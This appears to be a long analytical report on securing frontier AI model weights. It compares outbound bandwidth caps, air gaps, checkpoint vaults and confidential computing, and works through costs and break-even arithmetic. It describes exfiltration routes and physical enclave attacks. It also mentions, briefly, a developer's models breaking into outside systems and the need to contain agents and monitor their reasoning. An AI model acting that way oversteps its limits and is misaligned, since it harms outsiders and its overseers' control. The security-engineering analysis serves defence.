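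Late-stage isolation also affects reinforcement learning, which is harder to isolate than pre-training. Pre-training mostly runs settled code on a fixed body of text, but reinforcement learning needs many tools and simulated tasks, and thousands of researchers at OpenAI keep changing them. Those researchers would all have to work at the isolated site or send every change through screening. OpenAI's stored copy of the web removes only one obstacle, the need for live websites.

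### Capped outbound links

An outbound cap keeps a cluster connected but limits how much data can leave it each second. The cap protects weights because they are much larger than most other secrets.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. The controls limited the flow of data out of the environments that held model weights, and security systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had broken into many of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. Anthropic said that setting limits had also forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

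Anthropic still had the controls in 2026. The February report describes them as network restrictions that make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, and ai.rud.is lists them among ten controls in the August report. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have exceptions. None of these descriptions gives a transfer rate. Anthropic doesn't claim its protections would stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers with new zero-days, and says no frontier developer can yet stop them.

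Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. They put the cap on the link between a Weight Enclave and the rest of an air-gapped network, whereas Anthropic uses its limits on systems without an air gap. They also want developers to test regularly whether data can get out and to look for data hidden in normal traffic. The draft lets each developer set the rate and lists suitable values as an open question.

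### How low the cap has to be

The transfer-time formula also gives the cap, which is the size of the weights divided by the time a theft should take. If stealing a two-terabyte model should take a year, the cap is 16 trillion bits divided by 31.5 million seconds, or about 0.5 megabits per second. At four bytes per token, the link can carry roughly 16,000 tokens a second.

Suppose 30,000 agents run inside the enclave at once and share the link equally. The table shows how much each can send.

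| Time a theft should take | Cap | Tokens per second in total | Tokens per second for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 185 Mbit/s | 5.8 million | 193 |
| 1 week | 26 Mbit/s | 830,000 | 28 |
| 30 days | 6.2 Mbit/s | 190,000 | 6.4 |
| 1 year | 0.5 Mbit/s | 16,000 | 0.5 |

Which row applies depends on how soon the developer would notice a theft. A company confident of noticing within a week can set a cap about 50 times as high as one that assumes it would never notice. That confidence may be reasonable against criminals, the attackers Anthropic designed its controls for, but it is much harder to justify against a state, since some state-backed hackers have stayed in networks for years before anyone found them.

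Half a token a second is very little for an agent that writes, say, 50 tokens a second. A link that could carry the full output of 30,000 such agents would need a capacity of 1.5 million tokens a second, and a thief could use it to steal the whole model in under four days.

Sending each token as its number in the model's vocabulary would take about 18 bits instead of 32 and nearly double the allowance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save much more:

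- **Keep heavy users inside.** Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can run in the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary.
- **Remove the reasoning.** If nine-tenths of an agent's output is reasoning, returning only the rest cuts its traffic from 50 tokens a second to five. A theft over the resulting link would take about 39 days.
- **Combine and extract results.** A program in the enclave can combine thousands of answers into one summary, or send out only the parts somebody needs.
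- **Send plans instead of work.** The strongest model writes a plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. Within the one-year cap, each of the 30,000 agents could send a plan of about 950 tokens every half hour.

The cap applies only to data going out, so agents could still read large amounts of code and results. But experiments that the models design have to run outside the enclave, so an agent that writes its own experiments has to send out all their code. Under a tight cap, weaker models would write most of the code, and the developer would lose part of the benefit of the stronger model. Any monitor that reads the agents' reasoning would have to run inside the enclave.

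### When a cap fails

Thiergart and colleagues warn that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a developer needs other controls when they aren't. For a two-terabyte model, a one-year cap limits all output to 500 billion tokens a year. Selling access to a popular model would easily exceed that. Alibaba-linked operators allegedly drew roughly 300 billion tokens from Claude in three months, more than twice what the capped link could carry in that time.

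Smaller models are harder to protect this way. A distilled model of 200 gigabytes would need a cap of 0.05 megabits per second. The two-terabyte model would also need that cap if a thief needed only a tenth of the data, as RAND recommends assuming. Without the lower cap, stealing that tenth would take five weeks instead of a year. A thief with access to ten enclaves could also take a different tenth of the model from each, so the developer would have to divide one allowance among all the sites that hold a copy.

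A cap also does little to protect anything small. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful distillation attack, provided the copy also improves on high-risk tests. If each transcript had 50,000 tokens, an intruder who could use the model from inside could send them all out under the one-year cap in less than nine hours. Training code and research notes would take less time.

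Installing the cap takes little work on a cluster that produces little output. Most of the effort goes into tracing every outgoing data flow and redesigning research around the limit. Larger files, such as a model ready for release, have to leave on encrypted drives, which need guards and inspection because they bypass the cap.

### Partial measures compared with a full gap

The table assumes that each partial measure is the developer's only form of isolation.

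| Threat | Checkpoint vault | Late-stage isolation | Capped outbound link | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker abroad copies saved weights | Strong protection, except for checkpoints in use | Protects only checkpoints from the late phase | Slows the theft to weeks or months | Ends the remote route |
| A hacker abroad copies weights from a live run | No protection | Protects only the late phase | Slows the theft to weeks or months | Ends the remote route |
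| An insider carries out a drive | Needs a second person to release a stored copy | Depends on the site's guards | No protection | Depends on the site's guards |
| A hacker steals code and training methods | No protection | Protects work done at the isolated site | Little protection | Protects files on the isolated network |
| A hacker sabotages training remotely | Keeps earlier checkpoints clean | Protects only the late phase | Little protection, since commands can still come in | Blocks new commands, but not implants already in place |
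| A rival distills the model on sale | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Burden on research | Small | Large for reinforcement learning, small for pre-training | Small to large, depending on output | Largest |

A vault and a cap work well together because each addresses a kind of theft that the other can't prevent. The cap slows a thief who copies weights from a live run, and the vault makes it harder for an insider to get a stored copy onto a drive. A developer could introduce both without moving its researchers. But a hacker who got into the connected cluster could still use the model there, read the code and interfere with training.

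Anthropic has been testing stronger isolation on a small scale. Its archived goals describe a simulated research environment with isolated networks and "green lines", which are limited remote connections. In May 2026, after early discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototype environments and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

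## Confidential computing and encrypted weights compared with an air gap

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but ordinary hardware can't calculate with encrypted numbers, so a server has to decrypt the weights before using them. Anyone who controls that server can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by having the processor set aside a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that even the server's administrator can't read.

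### How a chip gets the key

Suppose a developer wants to run its model in a cloud company's data center.

1. When the accelerator starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and records a cryptographic fingerprint of what it loads.
2. The accelerator opens an encrypted session with an enclave on the server's main processor, where the software that feeds it runs.
3. The accelerator and the main processor each sign a report of their fingerprints, using keys that trace back to the manufacturer. This step is called attestation.
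4. The developer's key service, which can be in another building, checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. It sends the decryption key only if everything matches.
5. The weights arrive encrypted, and the hardware decrypts them only inside the protected area.
6. The hardware encrypts the model's answers again before they leave.

NVIDIA describes the first three steps as a chain of trust and leaves the user to check the report before continuing. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is stricter about the last two steps. It calls for the accelerator to block the rest of the server from accessing the accelerator's memory before decrypting anything, and to finish encrypting before restoring access.

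An intruder who copies encrypted weights from the server's disks can't read them, however fast the connection. But this protection depends on the key service. An administrator who can change the list of programs allowed to receive the key can add one that copies the weights, so changes to the list need two people's approval, as does access to a checkpoint vault.

### What the hardware offers

Intel and AMD server processors can run a whole virtual machine inside an enclave, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's accelerators extend this protection to the chips that run the model, starting with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200). Google Cloud offers H100s with Intel's TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). NVIDIA also supports a protected mode for servers with eight Hopper chips and Intel or AMD processors. Chips of the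 next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt the data they send one another.

The Rubin generation extends the enclave to a whole rack of 72 accelerators, and NVIDIA says these racks are in full production. Many of today's largest AI installations use the older Blackwell racks, whose main processor is Grace. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace and supported on its successor, Vera, so a developer that has just filled its data centers with Grace machines may have to wait until its next hardware purchase to use it. The main alternative to Rubin is AMD's Helios, which VentureBeat describes as based on open standards.

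Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential inference into production, according to *AI Security Priorities*. It notes that most work so far has been on inference rather than training.

### How much it slows a model down

Several groups have measured how confidential computing affects the performance of NVIDIA's accelerators. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) tested the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server of eight B200 chips with protection on and off. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services, also tested Blackwell.

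| Chip and source | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Chrapek and Copik's tests | Inference | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid's tests | Inference with well-tuned software | 1–3% |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid's tests | Inference with standard software | 30–40% |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid's tests | Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Blackwell, Tinfoil's tests | Inference, delay between tokens | About 1% to over 100% |
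| Blackwell, Tinfoil's tests | Training | 18–32% |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98 percent of normal performance, which fits the tuned figure but not the others. NVIDIA, Tinfoil and Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid's company) all benefit if the slowdown looks small, so Tinfoil's high slowdown figures deserve more weight than NVIDIA's low one.

The calculations themselves run at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips and the commands that the main processor sends to the accelerator. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer, so

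added time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

In one test, a popular inference program sent about 185 commands for each step of generating tokens. That added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, a slowdown of about 50 percent. In a simplified test, bundling all of a step's commands into one cut the slowdown to 4 percent. Standard software can also leave the accelerator idle while each new token travels back to the main processor, and a patch removed nearly all of that delay on a single chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200, where the slowdown is high for small batches and short inputs but shrinks as they grow.

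Good software makes a large difference to the cost. A company that needs 100,000 accelerators to serve its customers would need about 3,000 more if the slowdown were 3 percent, but between 43,000 and 67,000 more if it were 30 to 40 percent.

The slowdown from training a frontier model this way is much less certain. If the eight-chip results held for a whole run, a 100-day run would take 111 to 113 days by Asad and Grunseid's figures, and 122 to 147 by Tinfoil's. But frontier runs use thousands of servers, and on the hardware Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks the direct path between a network card and an accelerator's memory, so data going to another server has to pass through the main processors at both ends. They didn't measure the resulting slowdown, which could be large for a run that exchanges gradients every few seconds. A coming industry standard could restore the direct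 path, but it needs hardware and driver support that their test system lacked.

Confidential mode also turns off the tools engineers use to time each operation on the accelerator, because the timings could leak protected data. This is a minor nuisance for a finished model but a bigger one for researchers still trying to speed up a training run.

### Which threats each one stops

| Threat | Confidential computing | Air gap |
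|---|---|---|
| A hacker abroad takes over a server's operating system | Keeps the weights unreadable | Keeps the hacker from reaching the server |
| A dishonest administrator uses a legitimate login | Keeps the weights unreadable, unless the administrator also controls the key service | No protection by itself |
| A hacker abroad finds a flaw in the approved software | Little protection, because that software can read the weights | Keeps the hacker from reaching the software |
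| A thief walks out with a drive | Leaves the thief with encrypted files, if the weights stay encrypted in storage | Depends on the guards |
| Someone tampers with a running server | Weak on current chips | Depends on the guards |
| A spy steals code or research notes | Protects only what stays inside the enclave | Stops remote theft from the isolated network |
| A model in training attacks outside systems | No protection | Ends direct contact |

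The second and third rows show why neither measure can replace the other. An air gap didn't stop Snowden, but if his system had kept its files encrypted even from its own administrators, he would also have had to get past a key service.

Attestation shows which software is running but not whether that software is safe. An inference program that accepts requests from the internet may have a flaw that lets an attacker take control of it with a carefully written request. The attacker would then control an approved program inside the enclave that already has the key. According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the most advanced enclaves depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. An air gap doesn't fix those flaws, but it stops a hacker abroad from sending the request.

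### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the servers broke several commercial enclaves. Two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. In October a third attack, TEE.fail, worked on the latest Intel and AMD systems. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

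The researchers extracted secret keys from both companies' enclaves, including keys used for attestation. Because NVIDIA's protection relies on the main processor's enclave, they could also defeat the attestation of its accelerators. A machine with no working protection could therefore pass as a secure one, and a key service that accepted its attestation report would send it the key to the weights. A developer could reduce this risk by registering its own chips and refusing reports from any others. An attacker would then have to tamper with one of the registered machines, rather than any machine of the same kind.

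Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research doesn't change this position, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

His objection is strongest for rented servers. Customers use enclaves there because they don't want to trust the cloud company, whose technicians can open the machines. Enclaves still protect against an administrator who has only a remote login, and most cloud staff never enter the building. But a developer whose model runs at 30 sites can't vet everyone who enters them, and a host government could send in its own people. The $1,000 would not deter a foreign intelligence service. At a guarded, isolated site, an attacker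 would first have to get past the guards, so physical security makes up for the enclave's main weakness.

### What current accelerators still lack

Thiergart and colleagues list three gaps between commercial accelerators and what the SL5 Standard requires.

The first is dependence on the main processor. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, the main processor's enclave enforces memory isolation and verifies code. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to do both alone, so that the weights stay safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. TEE.fail showed that their concern was justified.

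Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. The accelerator has to hold the weights unencrypted while it calculates, so the Standard calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and the accelerator's memory, as well as the part that stores the keys.

The third gap is harder to close. An accelerator that runs only signed operations can still leak the weights if an attacker can choose the order in which they run. Ordinary work requires some operations that move numbers in memory and others that send results out. Each is harmless alone, but a compromised server could arrange them so that the result contains a piece of the model.

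Thiergart and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is Ascend-CC, a research design published in 2024 in which the AI accelerator protects its own memory without trusting the main processor, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. The other is to merge many operations into a few large ones and verify that those can't leak data, alone or together. A developer could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would make the developer's software more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either method can handle training and interpretability research, where the sequence of operations changes constantly.

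### How long better hardware will take

Ascend-CC is still a research design and would probably take years to reach a product, as chip security features generally do. That may be too late for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

A secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that never releases the weights, would go further than any enclave. *AI Security Priorities* describes a module with no operating system that would accept only a few fixed commands for running the model. Such a small design would give attackers fewer ways to attack it and might be simple enough to prove parts of it secure. The agenda suggests a target slowdown of under 10 percent.

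Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance good enough to stop a state would take 18 months to four years to develop, or until between early 2028 and mid-2030 if counted from the agenda's publication in July 2026. According to the agenda, the complete module is several years from production. Most of the planned work is on an inference-only chip, which wouldn't help with training because training changes the weights at every step.

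### Which to buy first

This comparison of the two measures uses the earlier formula for combining routes of theft, with the same invented inputs for the connected site and the air gap. It assumes that confidential computing halves the chances of remote and insider theft.

| Measure | Remote | Insider | Supply chain | P(theft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Confidential computing | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
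| Air gap | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

A company that sells its model through a connected inference fleet should invest in confidential computing first. It can't air-gap servers that answer the public, and a gap around training alone would leave the fleet at 0.60 once the model was on sale. Confidential computing also works best for inference. Inference software changes less often than research code, so the company can keep its list of approved versions short, and the slowdown can be as low as 1 to 3 percent. The company should start with rented sites, where outside administrators run the machines. It should also keep its best model off chips that lack the protection, because a thief needs only one readable copy.

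A company with a secret internal model should air-gap it before adopting confidential computing. Only its own staff use the model, so it loses no sales by cutting the connection. An air gap also protects research notes and code that never enter an enclave. With confidential computing, the researchers' constant code changes would make it hard to keep the list of approved code both current and strict, and the slowdown for a large training run is still unknown. Confidential computing is a good second step, mainly as a defense against the company's own administrators.

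Which measure should come first for the secret model depends on how much the company trusts its staff. With these inputs, confidential computing would become the better first choice if the chance of insider theft rose above about 0.35, provided it works as well against insiders as the example assumes. That is doubtful if those insiders can open the servers.

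## What isolation costs and when to adopt it

No developer has published the price of an air-gapped frontier site. The best evidence is one rough construction estimate and OpenAI's account of what a milder tightening cost it in 2026. The SL5 Standard's rules also allow estimates of some other costs.

### Buildings, computers and screening

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He doesn't separate the cost of the security features from that of the data center, and large AI data centers cost billions without any shielding. Isolation adds only the difference in cost between a secure site and an ordinary one, which may be a small part of his figure.

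That difference includes soundproofed and radio-shielded rooms with their own power conditioning, so that a spy can't learn anything from the electricity lines. Thiergart and colleagues want the shielding designed into the building from the start. They also let the developer choose which SCIF rules apply. A developer that only wants to protect its weights and keys can follow fewer rules than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of its research.

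Isolation also splits a company's computers into two groups that can't share work. A connected company can use research chips to serve customers at busy hours and return them to research at night. Once some of the chips are behind an air gap, the company has to buy enough for both peaks or accept that some will be idle.

Everything coming in needs screening, including datasets, code, configuration files and images. If a training set has 20 billion documents and the screening software wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers would have 20 million documents to read. At a minute each, that is a year's work for about 170 people. The draft allows developers to check only a sample, and most probably would. Deleting every flagged document would take less work and hardly shrink the training set, but people need to look at some of them to discover new kinds of attack.

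A researcher can't delete a flagged piece of code if an experiment depends on it, so the wait for screening is probably a bigger burden than the reviewers' salaries.

### Slower research and lost staff

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its stricter security for research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though the measures were far short of a full air gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions, fewer standing privileges and the removal of vulnerable shared services. A significant number of workloads were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

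A full air gap would probably slow research more. But OpenAI was rebuilding systems already in use, under pressure after the Hugging Face break-in. A company that designed an isolated site in advance would avoid some of that disruption. OpenAI also had a reason to stress its sacrifices while it was under public criticism.

Some of OpenAI's new costs would remain even with an air gap, because agents inside it could still tamper with code and other models. Help Net Security reports that monitoring increases the inference computing it covers by an estimated 20 percent. OpenAI has also reserved "substantial compute" for continuous attack exercises, according to the statement in ETV Bharat.

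OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total, or 7 percent of a year, and some work continued through both. An air gap, by contrast, slows work every day. If isolation makes research 10 percent slower, a developer is 1.2 months behind after a year. If research is a third slower, the developer is four months behind, which is the average gap between the best open and closed models.

Researchers also use many coding tools from other companies, and each one works on an isolated network only if its maker agrees to install a copy there. AI developers can at least run their own models inside the network.

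Some researchers would leave rather than work in a windowless room under escort. In mid-2025 Meta reportedly offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of up to nine figures (Wilkins, *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*). Few people receive such offers, but the size of the offers suggests how expensive losing a handful of the best researchers could be.

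### A rough yearly bill

The table adds up these costs for an imaginary developer with 1,000 researchers, a $30 billion site written off over five years, and a research budget of $15 billion a year. All the inputs are invented, so only the relative sizes of the costs matter.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Secure construction | Adds 10% to the price of the site | $600 million |
| Shielded offices | 150 square feet per researcher at $1,000 per square foot, over five years | $30 million |
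| Idle computers | A tenth of the site's capacity | $600 million |
| Screening | 170 reviewers at $150,000 | $25 million |
| Escorts | One for every five researchers, at $300,000 | $60 million |
| Lost hires | 20 people, at $10 million each | $200 million |
| Slower research | 10% of the research budget | $1.5 billion |
| Total | | About $3 billion |

Slower research makes up half of the total cost, while the offices, reviewers and escorts together make up less than 4 percent. If isolation slowed research by 30 percent instead of 10, the total would double to about $6 billion. A developer could learn more about its likely cost by having one team work under isolation for a few months than by getting a construction quote.

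### Would a company accept it?

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in October 2026 that separating AI data centers from the internet would in effect mean stationing research teams at data centers in Iowa or elsewhere, which he considered a huge overhead. According to UNN, he also doubted that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone.

Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted links to remote offices, which partly addresses this. Researchers would have to work in a shielded office rather than at home, but they wouldn't have to move to Iowa.

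In an online discussion of RAND's security levels, a former security practitioner predicted that nobody would ever adopt the SL5 measures, because either the isolation requirement or the supply chain rules would be enough to make organizations refuse. The practitioner didn't consider the measures unnecessary, but said organizations had often asked for a high level of assurance, refused the only way to get it, and then put in something much weaker and called it equivalent.

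This is one person's experience, but it fits how loosely people use "air-gapped" in public debate. The practitioner might well see the SL5 Standard's encrypted office links as another weaker substitute. But OpenAI accepted burdensome restrictions in 2026, and Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated environments, so developers will give up some speed for security. Neither company has yet isolated its main research network.

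A software developer who spent about six years on an air-gapped network is more hopeful, calling the work annoying but doable. The developer thinks an AI company that took the problem seriously could build an isolated workplace with an unusually good balance of convenience and security. However, military programmers can't easily leave for a competitor that lets them work from home, and an isolated network may suit ordinary software development better than AI experiments that change several times a day.

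### The break-even rule

A developer should isolate its model when

(fall in the probability of theft) × (loss from theft) > cost of isolation

with all three measured over the same period. In the earlier worked example, an air gap cut the chance of theft from 0.60 to 0.37 after the spy had shifted effort to insiders, a fall of 0.23. For every $1 billion that isolation costs, the loss from theft has to exceed about $4.3 billion. A developer that forgot the spy's response would count a fall of 0.37 and overstate the benefit by about 60 percent.

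The table applies the rule for one year, using the $3 billion bill. The losses are invented too.

| | Company that sells its model | Company that keeps its model for its own research | Government weighing the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from theft | $5 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected benefit of the gap | $1.2 billion | $9.2 billion | $23 billion |
| Bill for isolation | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
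| Sales lost to competitors | $3 billion | None | None |
| Result | $4.9 billion worse off | $6.2 billion better off | $20 billion better off |

The first company loses little from a theft by a foreign intelligence service, because most of its customers would not switch to a stolen copy. Most of the harm falls on others, which is Nevo's first reason companies underinvest in security. The government counts that harm, and it can ignore the lost sales if the customers go to another American company, since the country as a whole loses nothing.

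With these numbers, the government could pay the first company $4.9 billion a year to isolate its model and the country would still be better off. Whether a real government should do so depends mostly on the loss from theft, which is the hardest figure to estimate. The loss may be far below $100 billion if open models soon catch up with the stolen one, or far above it if the stolen model speeds up the thief's research.

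The reduction in risk is also uncertain. The practitioner doubted that even RAND's measures could protect a file in use from a state's top-priority operation for two years. If the air gap lowered the chance of theft by only 10 percentage points, the loss would have to exceed $30 billion, rather than $13 billion, to justify a $3 billion cost.

A developer should also compare the air gap with cheaper measures. In the earlier example, confidential computing alone reduced the chance of theft to 0.34. Adding an air gap would reduce it to about 0.21 if the spy again doubled the chance of success through insiders. Because that reduction is only 0.13, the loss from a theft would have to exceed about $23 billion to justify the cost of the gap. The gap would still be worthwhile for the research company and the government in the table, but by a smaller margin.

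The rule so far leaves out the harm that a developer's own agents can do to outsiders. A company whose models have already broken into other people's systems should include the expected harm from the next incident when it estimates the benefit of isolation.

### Building takes longer than deciding

A developer can't buy SL5 protection today at any price. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top state's most important operations. Adopting isolation now would therefore mean air-gapping an ordinary data center, which would stop remote theft but leave the building, staff and hardware much less secure than the Standard requires.

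The SL5 Task Force aims for developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 and able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A site that was ready in January 2028 and whose owner decided to switch immediately would have its model isolated by July, while a site ready only at the end of 2029 might not finish until mid-2030. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, so even on the Task Force's schedule, isolation may come after the models it is meant to protect.

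OpenAI's spending gives some idea of how far this automation has gone. By mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). Over 250 working days that is more than $150,000, which is probably less than the researcher's pay. OpenAI also acknowledged that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, while keeping them aligned. Both facts suggest that human researchers still mattered a great deal in 2026, though they don't rule out rapid change by 2028.

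### Now, later or an option

A developer can isolate its model now, prepare a site that it could isolate later, or do nothing until a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The table uses the same hypothetical costs and assumes that building a secure site from scratch takes three years.

| | Isolate now | Build the option | Wait for a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost before the need arises | $3 billion, plus any lost sales | About $630 million for construction and offices | None |
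| Time from the decision to isolation | Months, in an ordinary building | Six months, if the Task Force meets its goal | About three years |
| Main danger | Years of slower research for a model that may not need protection | Never using it | Leaving a dangerous model exposed for years |

A developer that waits to isolate its training until a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold may get little warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests over a few days in August that pointed to large advances in the Astra model's hacking ability. Together with expert assessments, the results led the company to conclude that it could no longer rule out the critical level of its own safety framework. It announced this the next day.

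A developer that got the same news about a model it wanted to isolate would still need six months, even with a site ready. It could pause training in the meantime, but that pause would be 13 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

A developer therefore has to decide to isolate before its models become dangerous. In the earlier calculation, the effective computing behind frontier models grew about fifteenfold a year, or roughly fourfold in six months. A developer that needs six months to isolate should therefore decide when its best model has about a quarter of the effective computing it expects a dangerous model to need. A developer with no site would have to decide three years ahead, when its models might have less than a thousandth of that computing and nobody could say much about their successors. These forecasts are rough because abilities don't always grow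 in step with computing.

A second trigger could be when a company uses more computing to run models for its own research than for its customers. An air gap then costs it fewer sales, and the model inside is worth more to a thief.

Building the option for three years would cost about $1.9 billion in this example and would bring isolation forward by two and a half years if the company needed it. The company that keeps its model for research gains $6.2 billion a year from isolation, or about $15.5 billion over those two and a half years. The option is therefore worth buying if the company sees more than a 12 percent chance of needing isolation. For the government, the threshold is about 4 percent. The company that depends on sales gains nothing from the option unless it expects its business to change.

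So the middle course looks best for most developers in 2026, but only if they can use it when needed. The owner could limit the risk of implants by keeping some of the hardware disconnected from the day it arrives.

Staff also need practice. The developer who worked on an isolated network for six years gives working from home as an example. A company that starts early can allow it at first and experiment with secure offices near employees' homes, whereas one that starts in an emergency will ban it because its security team will be too busy with other problems. Nevo says building the option to isolate doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That is true of buildings and tools, but teams will get less done while they rehearse isolation.

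### Moving first alone

A company that isolates alone bears the full burden, loses customers to competitors that stay connected, and may give its country little extra protection. This is the strongest part of Adler's objection. Suppose three companies have equally good models and a foreign service tries to steal all three. Each connected company has a 0.60 chance of having its model stolen, and each isolated company has a 0.37 chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the service gets at least one model is as follows.

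| Companies that isolate | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One | 90% |
| Two | 84% |
| All three | 75% |

The first company to isolate reduces the national risk by only about 4 percentage points, while the third reduces it by 9. The first company's isolation would reduce the risk even less if an intelligence service concentrated on the companies still connected.

The result is different if one company is well ahead. A thief who steals from the other two still doesn't have the best model, so the leader has the most to gain by isolating first, though it also has the most to lose if the air gap slows it down. Adler's objection is weaker still when the goal is to contain a company's own agents, because an isolated developer's models can't reach outside systems whatever its competitors do.

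Companies do sometimes tighten security on their own. In 2025, after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it, OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners and electronic airlocks at its offices, according to Wilkins. It also limited which employees could know about sensitive projects and where they could discuss them. None of these measures kept researchers from running experiments as usual, which may explain why OpenAI could adopt them on its own.

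A rule that covered every leading developer would remove much of the penalty for isolating first. In the break-even example, the company that sells its model would lose few customers because they would have no unrestricted competitor to switch to. Its yearly cost would fall from $6 billion to about $3 billion. Foreign developers could still gain. Governments could impose such a rule by law or make isolation a condition of large contracts, and they could pay part of the cost.

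Without government involvement, a company could promise to isolate its best model if its main competitors did the same. The September 2026 pledges on embedded evaluators show that such promises can spread quickly, but also that a company may deliver less than it promised. A promise to air-gap would be even easier to weaken because people use the term loosely, so each company would need an outside inspector to confirm what its competitors had cut off.
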